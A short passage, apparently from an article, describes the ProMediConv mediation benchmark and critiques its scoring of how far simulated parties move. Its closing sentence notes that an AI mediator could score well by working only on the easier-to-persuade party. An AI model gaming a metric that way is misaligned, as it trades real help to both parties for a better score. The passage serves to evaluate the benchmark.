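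Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) also measure how often simulated parties settle in *ProMediConv*, using 972 published mediation cases. They tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, which are far weaker than the best of late 2026. A settlement rate doesn't show how the parties' attitudes changed, so they also classified each party into one of four successive states and scored how far the parties moved, on average, during the talks.

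The average can be the same whether one party concedes or both do. It is 1 if both parties advance by one state, and also 1 if one party advances by two states and the other doesn't move. A mediator could therefore score well by working only on the party that is easier to persuade.
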